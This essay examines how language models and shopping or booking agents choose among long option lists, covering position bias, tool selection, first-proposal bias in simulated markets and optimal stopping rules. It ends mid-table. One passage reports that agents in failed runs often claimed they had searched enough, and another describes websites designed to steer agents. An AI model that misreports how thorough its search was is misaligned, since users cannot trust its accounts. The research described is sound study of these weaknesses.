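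So a model is less likely to pick a good option that comes late in the list, because it tends to prefer an earlier one. Lin and colleagues don't call this preference a full explanation, since they describe how the models behave and not the mechanism behind it. For the traveller, it would mean that the booking site's ranking strongly influences which hotel the agent picks. If the site gives a higher rank to hotels that pay it more commission, the agent would tend to favour them too.

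Lee and Son found that only two of their five models favoured the start of the list when it had 100 sentences and included the harder ones. HyperCLOVA X Think made 71% of its picks from the first 20 sentences, and EXAONE-4.0 made 64%. Gemini 3 Pro made 14% of its picks from the first 20 and 16% from the last 20, so it had no real preference for either end. It still made more mistakes on long lists, but they weren't concentrated at the front. A.X-4.0 leaned slightly towards the end.

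### Does reasoning first help?

Lin and colleagues tried to improve accuracy by asking the model to reason step by step, having it criticise its first choice, showing it worked examples, and having it compare options two at a time. Some of these methods raised accuracy, but none of them stopped it from falling as the lists grew. Two ways of reorganising the comparison helped more, and a later section covers them.

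The reasoning tests covered only Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Both are very small by the standards of late 2026, so the result may not carry over to models with far more training in reasoning. Yang and colleagues did find that thinking helped a lot when the model had to combine several records. On logs of up to 8,000 tokens, Qwen3.8-27B answered 96% of those questions correctly after thinking and 77% when it answered immediately.

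### What newer models do

*Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested several models newer than GPT-5.4, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 1,700 difficult exam and law questions with 4 to 32 options. Each model answered every question eight times, once with the options in their original order, once in reverse and six times in random orders. Most of the models ran with little reasoning.

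The order of the options hardly affected accuracy, which varied by between 1.1 and 2.6 points across the eight versions for each of the six general-purpose models. But many individual answers changed. When the researchers reversed the options, GPT-6.1 Sol changed its answer to 170 of the 1,700 questions. It went from right to wrong on 56, from wrong to right on 62 and from one wrong answer to another on 52, so its total of right answers rose by only six.

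Some of those changes might have happened if the researchers had just asked the same question twice, since language models don't always give the same answer. *Consider, Then Choose* (Huang, Teng and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Luna, another OpenAI model, which gave identical answers when asked the same question again. Shuffling the options still changed an average of 13% of its answers across five sets of questions.

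Their work also suggests why order matters more on longer lists. They had an older model, Qwen3-8B, sort bank customers' messages by what the customer wanted. Shuffling the options changed 4.7% of its answers when there were 2 options and 17% when there were 20. The researchers then had the model rate each option alone, so that order couldn't affect the ratings. Shuffling the list changed the answer only about 7% of the time when one option was far ahead on these separate ratings, but more than a third of the time when no option had more than 80% of the total probability.

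The order mostly breaks ties among a few leading candidates, and longer lists produce more near-ties. A short list can have the same problem if the question is hard. GPT-6 Luna changed 5.9% of its answers to the banking questions, which had 20 options, and 27.7% of its answers to much harder exam questions, which had only 10. So the site's ranking should affect the hotel agent's choice less when the agent is comparing prices than when it is guessing which of several hotels is quietest.

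Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, tested the limiting case of equally good options by giving three decision models lists of five identical copies of a correct answer. The decision version of GPT-6 Luna chose the first copy 98% of the time on two of his three question sets and 76% on the third. Liquid d1, from the company Liquid AI, chose it at least 97% of the time on all three. Jev was less consistent, and on one set it chose the last copy most often. Choosing the first of several identical hotels does not harm the traveller, but it is unfair to the other hotels.

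These tests of newer models used far fewer than 160 options. Song and colleagues stopped at 32, and Huang and colleagues at 20. The strongest models may well have improved on GPT-5.4's 77.5%, but we can't tell from these results by how much.

### Choosing documents and tools

Search engines have long faced a similar problem. Many first use a fast method to fetch a set of documents, then a slower, more thorough model, called a reranker, to put the best ones at the top. *Drowning in Documents* (Jacob, Lindgren and colleagues, 2024) found that giving the reranker more documents improved results at first, but the gains faded, and beyond some point the extra documents could make the results worse. Engineers had widely assumed that more documents could only help.

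Most of these rerankers read one document at a time alongside the search query, so their mistakes can't come from a long prompt or a document's place in the list. Evaluation noise is a more likely cause. Documents further down the first list are mostly irrelevant, but a reranker that scores enough of them will eventually overrate one. An agent comparing many hotels might make the same mistake.

*Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026) tests a reranker for research agents that reads many documents together. It reports that the agent's answers generally improved as the reranker received more documents, but levelled off or got worse after about 30 documents on one test and 40 on another. By then, the reranker had probably received most of the useful documents.

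Agents also choose among tools, which are functions they can call to do things like search a calendar or send a message. Each tool comes with a written description, and developers often put all the descriptions into the prompt. *LongFuncEval* (2025) found that nearly every model it tested chose less accurately when these descriptions filled 65,000 tokens or more. Mistral Large lost as much as 94% of its accuracy, while GPT-4o lost very little. Several models did better when the right tool came late in the list, which is another reason to doubt that models always favor early options.

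Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* describes a way around the problem. The model starts with a search function and loads descriptions of only the tools it finds, typically three to five. In Anthropic's own tests with large tool collections, this raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 49% to 74%. The newer Opus 4.5, which already handled the full list much better, improved from 79.5% to 88.1%. According to Anthropic's *Tool search* documentation, accuracy starts to fall at 30 to 50 tools.

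Two other papers also found that models were less accurate with longer lists. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) reports that accuracy was 10 to 16 points lower when models were given 100 search results than when they were given 10, although the longer list almost always included a relevant one. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026), even a list of five was sometimes too long. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool 87.1% of the time when it was always shown five, and 93.1% when a program adjusted the number to the request and usually showed fewer.

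Shortening the list can also lower performance. *TRACER* (2026) tested a filter that showed GPT-5.4 only 5 of 128 tools, which improved its choices by 4.7 points. On a set of banking tasks, however, GPT-5.4 scored at least 3.4 points higher with the full list than with any version of the filter.

The largest decline is explained by a list that was too long for the prompt. In *Enrich-Retrieve-Rank* (2026), Amazon's small Nova Micro model picked a right tool 85% of the time from a list of 10 and 12% of the time from a list of 7,278. The software put the tools in the longest list in alphabetical order, kept as many as would fit and dropped the other 4,023 without warning, so the model couldn't choose them. A hotel agent could miss listings in the same way if its software cuts off a long page, and the traveller would have no way of knowing.

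### When nothing on the list fits

Most of these tests always include a right answer, but a real agent may have to choose from 160 hotels, none of which is both quiet and priced under 150.

*ZeroPoint* (2026) tested a small decision model that can answer "none of these". Half of the questions had no correct option. The model made the right decision 90.5% of the time with 20 options and 68.2% of the time with 150. It gave each wrong option a little weight, which added up in longer lists. When no option was correct, the combined weight of the listed options exceeded that of "none of these" in 6% of cases with 20 options and 74% with 150.

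That result comes from one small model with an unusual design, and a larger one might do better. But it is consistent with the Visa benchmark, in which models often bought something when they shouldn't have. A long list nearly always contains a few hotels that look almost right, and an agent that has trouble rejecting all of them will book one.

### A wrong pick can still be a better hotel

Lin and colleagues count every wrong answer as equally wrong. This makes sense for a diagnosis, since a patient with pneumonia gains nothing from a longer list of other diseases. It makes less sense for choosing a hotel, because the second-best hotel is usually almost as good as the best, and a longer list may contain better hotels than a short one.

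Suppose every hotel has a rating from 0 to 100 for how well it suits the traveller, all ratings are equally common, and the site lists the hotels in random order. The best of the first 5 would average 83, and the best of 160 would average more than 99. Suppose also that the agent is as accurate as GPT-5.4 was on the diagnosis task, and that it picks one of the other hotels at random whenever it misses the best one. With 5 hotels, it almost always finds the best one, and its picks average about 83. With 160 hotels, it misses the best one 15 times as often, but its picks average about 88.

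With 640 hotels and an accuracy of 49%, the average drops to about 74, which is worse than with 5 hotels. So the list can grow a long way before the loss of accuracy outweighs the better selection. In practice, that point could come much later, because an agent that misses the best hotel will probably pick another good one rather than a random one. It could also come sooner if the site already puts the most suitable hotels first, since the rest of the list would then add very little.

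Some agents benefit from having more to choose from. *MCPVerse* (Lei, Yang et al., 2025) gave models access to more than 550 working tools and scored them on whether they completed the task, whichever tools they used. Most did worse with the larger collection, but Claude 4 Sonnet did better. Perhaps the extra tools gave it more ways to complete a task, which a test that accepts only one right tool would have missed.

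### Is this choice overload?

The resemblance between *Overwhelmed by Choice* and the jam table study is fairly loose, despite the paper's title. Choice overload in people concerns motivation and satisfaction. A shopper who leaves without jam, for example, may have lost interest. Lin and colleagues measured whether a model picked the right answer, and it always had to pick something, so picking diagnosis 7 when the right one was 143 was an error of judgment.

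The closest human parallel is the experiment with sums written in words. But people in that experiment may have stopped searching early to save effort, and a model that has the whole list in its prompt gains nothing by stopping early.

*Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) reports that as tool descriptions took up more of the prompt, the share of cases in which the model called no tool rose from 8% to 19%. This looks a bit like a shopper faced with many options leaving without buying anything. But the ZeroPoint model became less likely to reject everything as its list grew. If long lists affected models the way they are supposed to affect people, we'd expect both models to become less likely to choose.

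People and models both have more trouble when the options are hard to tell apart. This could be because similar things are hard for anyone to compare, so it doesn't mean that people and models fail for the same reason. The remedies may also differ. Giving a traveller more time, or helping them work out what they want, addresses two of the conditions that make overload more likely in people, but neither would stop Llama-3.1-8B from choosing among the first 32 options.

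## What do agents do when they control the search themselves?

A booking agent can change which options it considers and put off its choice, unlike a model that picks from a fixed list. It chooses the search terms, decides which hotels to ask about a quiet room, and either pays as soon as one replies or waits for the others. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) gave agents this freedom in a simulated market, where each customer's gain or loss could be measured.

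### A market run by agents

In the larger version of the market, 100 agents each shop for a customer and 300 agents each represent a business. The businesses are Mexican restaurants in one set of tests and home-improvement contractors in another, and the researchers invented all the data. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two amenities, such as crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music.

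Search results give only the names and descriptions of businesses. The customer's agent has to message the business's agent to learn prices and amenities. The business can reply with a proposal that lists items and a price, and the customer's agent buys by paying for a proposal.

A purchase satisfies the customer only if it includes every item and amenity they wanted. The customer's gain, which economists call utility, is

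*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*

where *V* is what the complete order is worth to the customer, *F* is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't, and *P* is the price. The researchers set *V* at twice the average price of the items. Suppose the items cost $20 on average, so the complete order is worth $40. A customer who pays $18 for it gains $22. A customer who pays $18 at a restaurant without live music loses $18 and would have done better to buy nothing. Adding up these gains and losses gives the market's "consumer welfare". The researchers ran each test five times.

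Each customer's agent was told to find the business that met every requirement at the lowest price. When given the three best matches, the strongest models came close to the highest possible welfare. Agents did less well when they had to search for themselves, but most of the commercial models still beat both choosing at random among restaurants with the right dishes and buying from the cheapest of those restaurants without checking its amenities.

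### More results, worse purchases

Bansal and colleagues then varied the number of search results from 3 to 100, and welfare fell for every model. In the restaurant market, welfare with 100 results instead of 3 was 4.3% lower for GPT-4o, 44% lower for GPT-5 and 65.4% lower for Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives approximate figures from Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a post by the same team. The highest possible welfare was about 2,200.

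| Model | Welfare with 3 results | Welfare with 100 results | Messages per customer with 100 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 | 5 to 10 |
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 | 5 to 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 | over 110 |
| GPT-5 | 2,000 | 1,100 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 | 10 to 15 |

The post's text lists 1,400 for GPT-5 with 100 results, but its chart shows about 1,100, which matches the paper's 44%. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning in these tests, so it might lose less with more reasoning.

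Most of the models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o lost little welfare, apparently because they used the descriptions to pick suitable businesses. Claude Sonnet 4 sent slightly more messages, often to businesses that didn't offer what the customer wanted. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted every business in its results, so it didn't have to guess which ones were suitable, but it still lost about a fifth of its welfare. It finished well behind GPT-4.1, which sent less than a tenth as many messages.

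The design of the market suggests that longer lists mostly added useless results, which is a simpler description than the "paradox of choice" Bansal and colleagues propose. They built the businesses around the customers' orders, which works out at three businesses per customer, and a business built for one customer could not fill another's order. At least 97 of the 100 search results were therefore useless to the customer. GPT-5 reached about 90% of the highest possible welfare with 3 results, so short lists evidently contained a suitable restaurant most of the time, and longer ones could add little.

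This makes the test more like finding the one right diagnosis among 160 than like choosing a hotel. The results are good evidence that irrelevant options mislead agents, but they don't show what happens when the extra options are good.

The scoring also penalizes mistakes heavily. At average prices, a wrong purchase loses as much welfare as a right one gains. If all 100 of GPT-5's customers had received the right order at the average price, replacing 22 of those orders with wrong ones would have reduced welfare by 44%.

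### The first offer usually wins

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether agents favour businesses that come first. In the test of search results, they listed three identical businesses and changed only the order. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often, so they showed no sign of the preference for early options that smaller models show on long lists. The small model Qwen3-4B preferred the last business, choosing it 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors.

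The order in which proposals arrived mattered much more. According to Microsoft, GPT-4o paid for the first proposal every time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 93.3% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 86.7%. GPT-4.1 was the least biased, but it still chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

That ratio is imprecise. The percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from only about 15 purchases. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 had chosen the third proposal instead of the first in one more purchase, its ratio would have dropped from 14 to 6.5. GPT-4.1's ratio for contractors was 4.5, which is below the quoted range. Still, a model that chose at random would almost never pick the first proposal 14 times out of 15, so the preference for the first proposal is clear.

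It is less clear that this preference harmed anyone in the test. If the proposals were identical, as the businesses were in the test of search results, the customer lost nothing when the agent took the first. But agents often paid without waiting for another proposal, so they couldn't have known whether a later one would be better. They had little reason to hurry, because the utility formula includes no penalty for time or messages and businesses couldn't withdraw a proposal. An agent could have collected several and gone back to the best.

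If real booking agents behave like this, a hotel might gain more from an automatic reply system than from thicker windows. Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses would compete on speed rather than on price and quality.

Bansal and colleagues also hypothesize that first-proposal bias helps explain the damage from long lists. An agent with more search results would start more conversations with unsuitable businesses. These would fill its prompt with irrelevant text and make the first proposal, which the agent tends to accept, more likely to be a bad one. They add that the effect may come from the models' limitations combined with the researchers' own design decisions, and may not be inherent to markets run by agents.

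The hypothesis fits Gemini 2.5 Flash, which contacted every business. It fits Claude Sonnet 4 less well, because it sent few messages even with 100 results and still lost the most. Its losses seem to have come from an earlier step, choosing which businesses to contact. Holding back every proposal until all the businesses had replied could test the hypothesis. If first-proposal bias caused most of Gemini's losses, they should then largely disappear.

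A first offer can also anchor agents that don't accept it, influencing what they offer even if they keep looking. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), agents traded by posting offers to buy or sell. The rules required each offer to improve on the last one from the same side, which kept that side's later offers close to the first. The other side's opening offers also clustered around that first offer, although no rule required it.

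### Settling early is not satisficing

The evidence doesn't support Microsoft's description of most of the models as readily accepting the first "good enough" options, or Bansal and colleagues' description of the behaviour as satisficing. A satisficer rejects options that fail its standard, even if they come first. In this market the agent had an explicit standard, a list of the items and amenities its customer wanted, and an agent that accepts an offer because it came first isn't applying that standard.

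Suppose the hotel agent messages five hotels, and the first to reply offers a room above a tram stop for 140. A satisficer that requires a quiet room keeps waiting, while an agent with first-proposal bias books the room above the tram stop. If the first reply had offered a quiet courtyard room at the same price, both agents would have booked it, and the traveller could not have told them apart.

The test of proposal order has the same limitation. If all of the proposals met the customer's requirements, a satisficer would also have taken the first one every time. To distinguish satisficing from simply taking the first proposal, researchers would need to make the first proposal miss a requirement, for example by leaving out the live music, and count how often the agent still paid for that proposal.

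The welfare figures are more informative. A satisficer that checked every requirement correctly might pay more than necessary, but it would never pay for the wrong order, and adding unsuitable businesses to the list would mainly make its search longer. Customer welfare with Claude Sonnet 4 fell by about $12 per customer (1,200 in total), in a market where the paper's sample dishes cost between $6 and $11. Higher prices can hardly explain such a large loss, so many customers must have received the wrong order or none at all.

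Satisficing, which here means choosing the first suitable restaurant, would also have done only part of the job, since the agents' instructions were to find the lowest price among businesses that met every requirement. But that would have been a much smaller failure than buying a meal the customer didn't ask for.

*CAVEAT* (2026) has a better example of agents that stop at an acceptable option. It tests shopping agents on websites designed to steer their choices. The researchers reviewed 200 randomly chosen runs and found that in failed runs, the agent often compared only a few of the visible options before settling on a product that met the user's hard requirements. They call this "premature search closure". Agents in successful runs searched more widely. But agents in both groups often said they had searched enough, so a user can't rely on an agent's own assurance.

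The same researchers consider it reasonable to stop after a few acceptable options when the first results are an unbiased sample of what is available. Stopping early becomes risky when the website decides what the agent sees first. In one of their tests, making a product more prominent raised the number of runs in which agents visited it from 45 to 60 out of 60, and the number in which they bought it from 0 to 48. Agents had usually found the product before the change without buying it, so prominence must also have affected how they judged it.

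A record of an agent's clicks often can't show why the agent stopped searching early. In an example from *MemoryArena* (2026), GPT-5-mini searched for a gel moisturizer, opened the first result and bought it for $19.99. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash kept looking and bought the fifth result, which cost $13.45 and fitted the request better. *MemoryArena* calls GPT-5-mini's behaviour "satisficing", but the agent may have either checked the moisturizer against the request and found it acceptable or bought it without checking.

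### Where a product appears on the page

Most shopping agents read a page of products instead of waiting for proposals, so the page's layout may matter more to them than the speed of a reply. Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues built a mock online shop to measure this in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* They randomly changed each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and labels to estimate the effect of each separately. The models preferred cheaper products with higher ratings and more reviews, as most people would. Position also affected their choices, but the effect differed between models.

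Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner of the page, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. Moving it to the top left corner gave only half that increase. Moving a product from the second row to the first offset roughly a doubling of its price for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, and a price increase of about 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

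These effects didn't depend on how the page looked. When the agents received the products as a plain text list, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first position and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference, so the traveller probably can't solve the problem by adding that instruction to the request.

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared agents with people on a simpler choice. Each agent had two product pages open in separate tabs and had to put one product in the cart. The researchers' software could change the pages before the agent saw them, for example to make the prices equal. The researchers tested 17 models in more than 80,000 trials.

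When the products had their original prices and ratings, the order in which agents viewed them had no clear effect on most models, but GPT-4.1 Nano was 89 percentage points more likely to choose a product if it viewed that product first. When the researchers made both price and rating equal, order had a significant effect on 13 of the 17 models, and 12 of those favoured the product they viewed second. The effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro grew from 2 percentage points to 47. GPT-5 and o3 showed no significant preference for either position.

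So order seems to matter most when the agent sees little other difference between the options, as it did in the tests of fixed lists. That could hurt the traveller if two hotels look equal to the agent but differ in something it hasn't checked, such as noise.

For 14 of the 17 models, having the higher rating made a product 34 to 81 percentage points more likely to be chosen, even though the paired products' ratings differed by at most 10 points on a 100-point scale. When ratings were equal, most models strongly preferred the cheaper product. Llama 4 Maverick favoured it by 93 percentage points.

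Cherep and colleagues gave the same pairs of products to 30 people, who made 50 choices each. Product order changed people's choices by 4 points, ratings changed them by 5 and price by 9.4, but none of these effects was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that agents are far more biased than people.

That conclusion is fair for order, which gives the buyer no information about the product, but less fair for price. If two products have the same rating and look much alike, it is sensible to take the cheaper one almost always. The people in the study weren't spending their own money, so they may have had little reason to compare prices carefully. A group of 30 is also too small to rule out moderate effects.

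A more serious concern is that the agents seemed to decide mainly on ratings and to use price when ratings were equal. A small advantage in price or rating could count almost as much as a large one. In real trade-offs, the size of the difference matters. Someone who wants a quiet night would be more tempted by a noisier hotel that costs 50 less than by one that costs 5 less.

Agents focused even more narrowly when they were told a preference. Cherep and colleagues added a sentence about the user, such as "The user is on a tight budget," to the instructions for six of the models. The preference then dominated the choice and largely suppressed the effect of everything else. An agent asked for a "quiet" hotel could therefore pick the quietest one on the list even if it was a very long walk from the station. It would have followed the instruction but neglected other things the traveller wanted.

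The direction of the order effect also seems to depend on how the agent sees the options. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed models two product cards in one prompt, and the models chose the first too often. In the study by Cherep and colleagues, the agents opened one page after the other, and most of them favoured the second when price and rating were equal. The page they read last may have had more influence.

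Buecheler and colleagues also point out that this bias is easy to miss. If a model always picks the first of two products, and researchers put each product first in half of the trials, each product wins 50% of the time and the model appears to have no preference. Researchers have to count how often each position wins as well as how often each product does.

### Tests with newer models

The models tested in Magentic Marketplace are now more than a year old, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of its tests of list length or proposal order with the models of late 2026. The 10-to-30-fold advantage was measured on the older models. Newer ones may have improved, whether from better reasoning or from training in when to stop.

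Besbes and colleagues extended their tests of position effects to Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the effects still differed from model to model. A site that wanted to treat hotels fairly therefore could not choose one layout that was neutral for every agent.

The newer simulated markets address other questions. *BazaarBench* (2026) records safety failures, not whether agents favour the first offer. Its agents, which run on models such as GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, buy and sell second-hand goods for 30 simulated days, with stock drawn from more than 20,000 eBay items.

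In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, volunteers let Claude agents trade real possessions they wanted to get rid of, and the company secretly varied which model represented them. People represented by Claude Opus 4.5 got better outcomes than those with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but the people with the weaker model didn't notice that they had done worse. A traveller whose agent books the first hotel to reply may not notice either, since they never see later offers. *Project Deal* was a pilot, however, and it didn't isolate how the agents searched or when they stopped.

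## When is one more option worth looking at?

The agents in *Magentic Marketplace* often paid for the first proposal they received without checking whether a second would be better. Optimal stopping is a way to work out whether another option is worth looking at.

### The secretary problem

The best-known puzzle in this field is about hiring. An employer interviews a known number of applicants one at a time, in random order. After each interview, the employer knows only how the applicant ranks against those seen so far, and must hire or reject them immediately. Rejected applicants cannot be called back. The employer succeeds only by hiring the best applicant.

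The best strategy is to reject roughly the first 37% of applicants, however good they are, and then hire the first one who beats them all. The exact share is 1/*e*, where *e* is about 2.718. An employer who rejects too few will set a low standard and probably hire someone before meeting the best applicant, but if the employer rejects too many, the best applicant is probably among them. The strategy finds the best applicant about 37% of the time, whether there are 100 applicants or 100 million.

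With 160 hotels, the agent would reject the first 59 and then book the first one that beat them all. In 37% of searches the best hotel would be among those 59, so the agent would find nothing better in the rest of the list and would have to book hotel 160, whatever it was like.

The 37% rule is a poor fit for a booking site, where an agent that has read all 160 listings can simply go back to the best one. The puzzle behind the rule also treats the second-best hotel as just as much of a failure as the worst. Suppose instead that the agent wants a good hotel on average, and that hotels' values to the traveller are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Even if the agent can't return to earlier hotels and knows only how those it has seen rank against each other, it should reject the first 12 instead of the first 59. Its bookings would then average 0.92, compared with 0.81 under the 37% rule.

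The secretary problem comes closer to fitting a used-car sale where the seller wants an answer tonight. But an agent can usually see a car's price and mileage, which give it much more information than a ranking. The problem also ignores the time and money that interviews take, so it can't help an agent decide whether another look is worthwhile.

### The reservation value

Suppose the best hotel so far is worth *y* to the traveller, and opening another listing costs *c* and reveals a hotel worth *x*. If the new hotel is worse, the agent keeps the old one and gains nothing. If it is better, the agent gains *x* − *y*. Before subtracting *c*, the average gain is therefore E[max(*x* − *y*, 0)], where E means the average over all the hotels the agent might find.

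This gain shrinks as *y* rises, because a good hotel is harder to beat. The reservation value *z* is the point at which the gain exactly equals the cost:

*c* = E[max(*x* − *z*, 0)]

The agent books the first hotel it finds that is worth *z* or more.

To decide whether to keep searching, the agent needs to consider only the next listing, even if it could open ten more. If that listing isn't worth the effort of opening it, later ones won't be either, because the best hotel found so far can only improve. This holds only if every listing takes the same effort to open and comes from the same known range of hotels.

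If hotel values are again spread evenly from 0 to 1, a new hotel has a 1 − *z* chance of beating *z*, and the average gain when it does is (1 − *z*)/2. The expected gain from one more look is therefore (1 − *z*)²/2, which equals the cost of the look, *c*, when *z* = 1 − √(2*c*). *Applications. Markov Models*, a textbook chapter on stopping problems, derives this result. If *c* is 0.02, *z* is 0.8.

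One hotel in five is worth at least 0.8, so the agent opens five listings on average. The hotel it books is worth 0.9 on average, and subtracting the search cost of 0.1 for five listings leaves a net payoff of 0.8. This equals *z* because, as the chapter shows, the reservation value is always the average net payoff of the best strategy.

| Strategy | Hotels examined | Average value of the hotel booked | Net payoff |
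|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first hotel worth 0.8 or more | 5 on average | 0.900 | 0.800 |
| Always examine 6 and take the best | 6 | 0.857 | 0.737 |
| Examine 100 and take the best | 100 | 0.990 | -1.01 |
| Examine all 160 and take the best | 160 | 0.994 | -2.21 |

Examining six listings is the best fixed policy at this cost, but it yields less than the stopping rule, which responds to what the agent has found so far. With the rule, one search in five ends after a single listing, and about one in ten goes beyond ten. An agent that always examines six keeps searching after it has found an excellent hotel and stops even if it has seen only poor ones.

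Recall makes no difference to this rule as long as the list doesn't run out. A hotel the agent passed over for being worth less than 0.8 will still be worth less than 0.8 later, so the agent has no reason to go back to it. Recall does matter on a short list, because the agent may reach the end without finding a hotel worth at least 0.8. With only ten hotels, this would happen in about one search in ten, and the agent would then have reason to return to the best of the ten.

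### What happens when reading gets cheaper

Suppose the traveller would pay 100 more for the best hotel than for the worst. A cost of 0.02 then means 2 per listing, which might be reasonable for a few minutes of the traveller's time. If an agent can read a listing for 2 cents, *c* is 0.0002, *z* rises to 0.98 and the agent opens 50 listings on average. The agent reads only ten times as many listings when each is a hundred times cheaper, because the better the hotel it has already found, the less likely the next one is to beat it.

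At a fifth of a cent per listing, the agent would open 158 listings on average if the list never ended, so it might as well read all 160.

But phone calls and questions to the traveller still take a lot of time and effort, so the agent needs a rule for options that differ in how hard they are to examine and how good they might turn out to be.

### Which option to examine first

The economist Martin Weitzman solved this problem in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). He imagined Pandora facing a row of closed boxes, each with its own opening cost and its own known range of possible rewards. She may open as many as she likes, in any order, but can keep only one reward.

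To solve this, Pandora calculates a reservation value for each box separately, using the same formula as before, without having to work out how the boxes interact. She opens the boxes in order from the highest reservation value to the lowest, and stops once her best reward so far exceeds the reservation value of every closed box.

Suppose the agent has two hotels left to check. A chain hotel is certain to be worth 0.6, and confirming that it has a room costs 0.05, so its reservation value is 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55. A guesthouse has a 40% chance of having a free courtyard room, which would be worth 1. Otherwise it is worth 0 to the traveller. Phoning to find out costs 0.1. The guesthouse's reservation value *z* solves 0.4 × (1 − *z*) = 0.1, so *z* is 0.75.

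The agent should therefore call the guesthouse first, although the guesthouse's average net payoff on its own is lower than the chain hotel's (0.3 compared with 0.55). If the agent checks the chain hotel first, it will have an option worth 0.6, which is below 0.75, so it will call the guesthouse anyway. If it calls the guesthouse first, there is a 40% chance that it can skip the chain hotel. Skipping it saves 0.05, so calling the guesthouse first raises the average payoff from 0.61 to 0.63.

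In Weitzman's own example, a company can research two technologies but will use only one. The first would save it either 100 or 55, with equal chances. The second has a 20% chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. The first is cheaper and quicker to research, has a higher average saving and is less risky, yet the company should research the second one first. After allowing for interest, the expected gain is 56.3 in that order and 55.9 in the reverse order. If we ignore interest, the reservation values are 70 for the first technology and 140 for the second. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey of later work, explains that opening the riskier box first gives the searcher more information about what to do next.

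A box's reservation value depends only on how good its reward might be and how likely that is. How bad the reward might be doesn't matter, because Pandora can leave it behind. An agent following this rule would start with the hotels that have a small chance of being excellent, provided it could recognize a bad one after looking.

When each option either succeeds or fails and all successes are worth the same amount, *R*, the reservation value simplifies to *R* − *c*/*p*, where *p* is the chance of success. If every quiet hotel is equally good for the traveller, the agent should start with the hotel that has the highest chance of being quiet per unit of cost.

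### Where the hotel search breaks the rules

Weitzman listed several things the model leaves out and warned that the rule "does not readily generalize". Some of these matter when choosing a hotel. For example, the model assumes that opening one box reveals nothing about the others, but if reviews of one hotel mention trams at five in the morning, the agent has also learned that the hotel next door may be noisy.

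Adam (1999), in *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative*, showed that reservation values remain optimal for a large class of learning rules when the agent learns what is available as it searches. The agent has to update its reservation values as it learns.

Pandora must also open a box before she can keep what is in it, but an agent can book a hotel without reading its reviews. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, found that letting the searcher take one box unopened can change both the best search order and the best stopping point. Suppose only one hotel has rooms left. It has an 80% chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth nothing, and checking costs 0.3. Booking it unseen is worth 0.8 on average, compared with 0.5 if the agent checks first. A traveller who needs a bed and would take the room anyway has no reason to check.

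Weitzman's model also excludes parallel search, which is easy for software. An agent can open 20 listings at once, and if delay matters more than money, this may be better than making 20 careful decisions in a row. The agent would then apply the stopping rule to batches.

### Learning what is available

Calculating a reservation value requires knowing how good the remaining options are likely to be, which an agent new to a city doesn't know. Researchers have worked on this problem for cases where the options are a language model's own answers.

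A common way to improve a model's output is Best-of-*N* sampling. The model writes *N* answers to the same question, a second model called a reward model scores each one, and the user gets the answer with the highest score. The developer usually fixes *N* in advance, so the system writes 32 answers even if the second one was excellent. Each answer is like a box that takes computation to open and holds an unknown score.

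*Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) applies Weitzman's rule without assuming that the range of scores is known. After generating a minimum number of answers, the method uses the upper half of their scores to estimate how common very high scores are. It then calculates a cautious upper limit for the reservation value and stops when the best score so far exceeds that limit. The limit is high when there are few answers, so the method keeps generating answers. As it generates more, the limit approaches the true reservation value.

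A fixed score threshold would not work, because a score of 5 may be outstanding for one question and ordinary for another. The researchers therefore compared each answer's score with the estimated 99th percentile for that question, and converted the comparison into a rough probability that a user would accept the answer.

Tests of the method used 200 prompts, four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and two reward models. In one experiment, where the user set a target quality, the method matched the quality of a fixed *N* with 15% to 35% fewer answers, and the savings were larger for stricter targets. When both had the same average budget, the method won more than 54% of comparisons at most cost settings, with ties counting as half. This modest advantage comes from shifting effort from easy questions to hard ones.

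In *BEACON*, Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025) reported larger savings from a similar idea. They assume that scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an unknown mean and spread. Their method generates three answers, estimates the mean and spread from their scores, and updates both estimates after each further answer. It stops when the expected improvement is too small to justify generating another answer. It therefore stops early if the best answer scores far above the rest, or if the scores are so similar that another answer is unlikely to be much better.

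The table shows their accuracy percentages on mathematics problems, using the larger of their two reward models.

| Model | One answer | Best of 32 | With the stopping rule | Answers used, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
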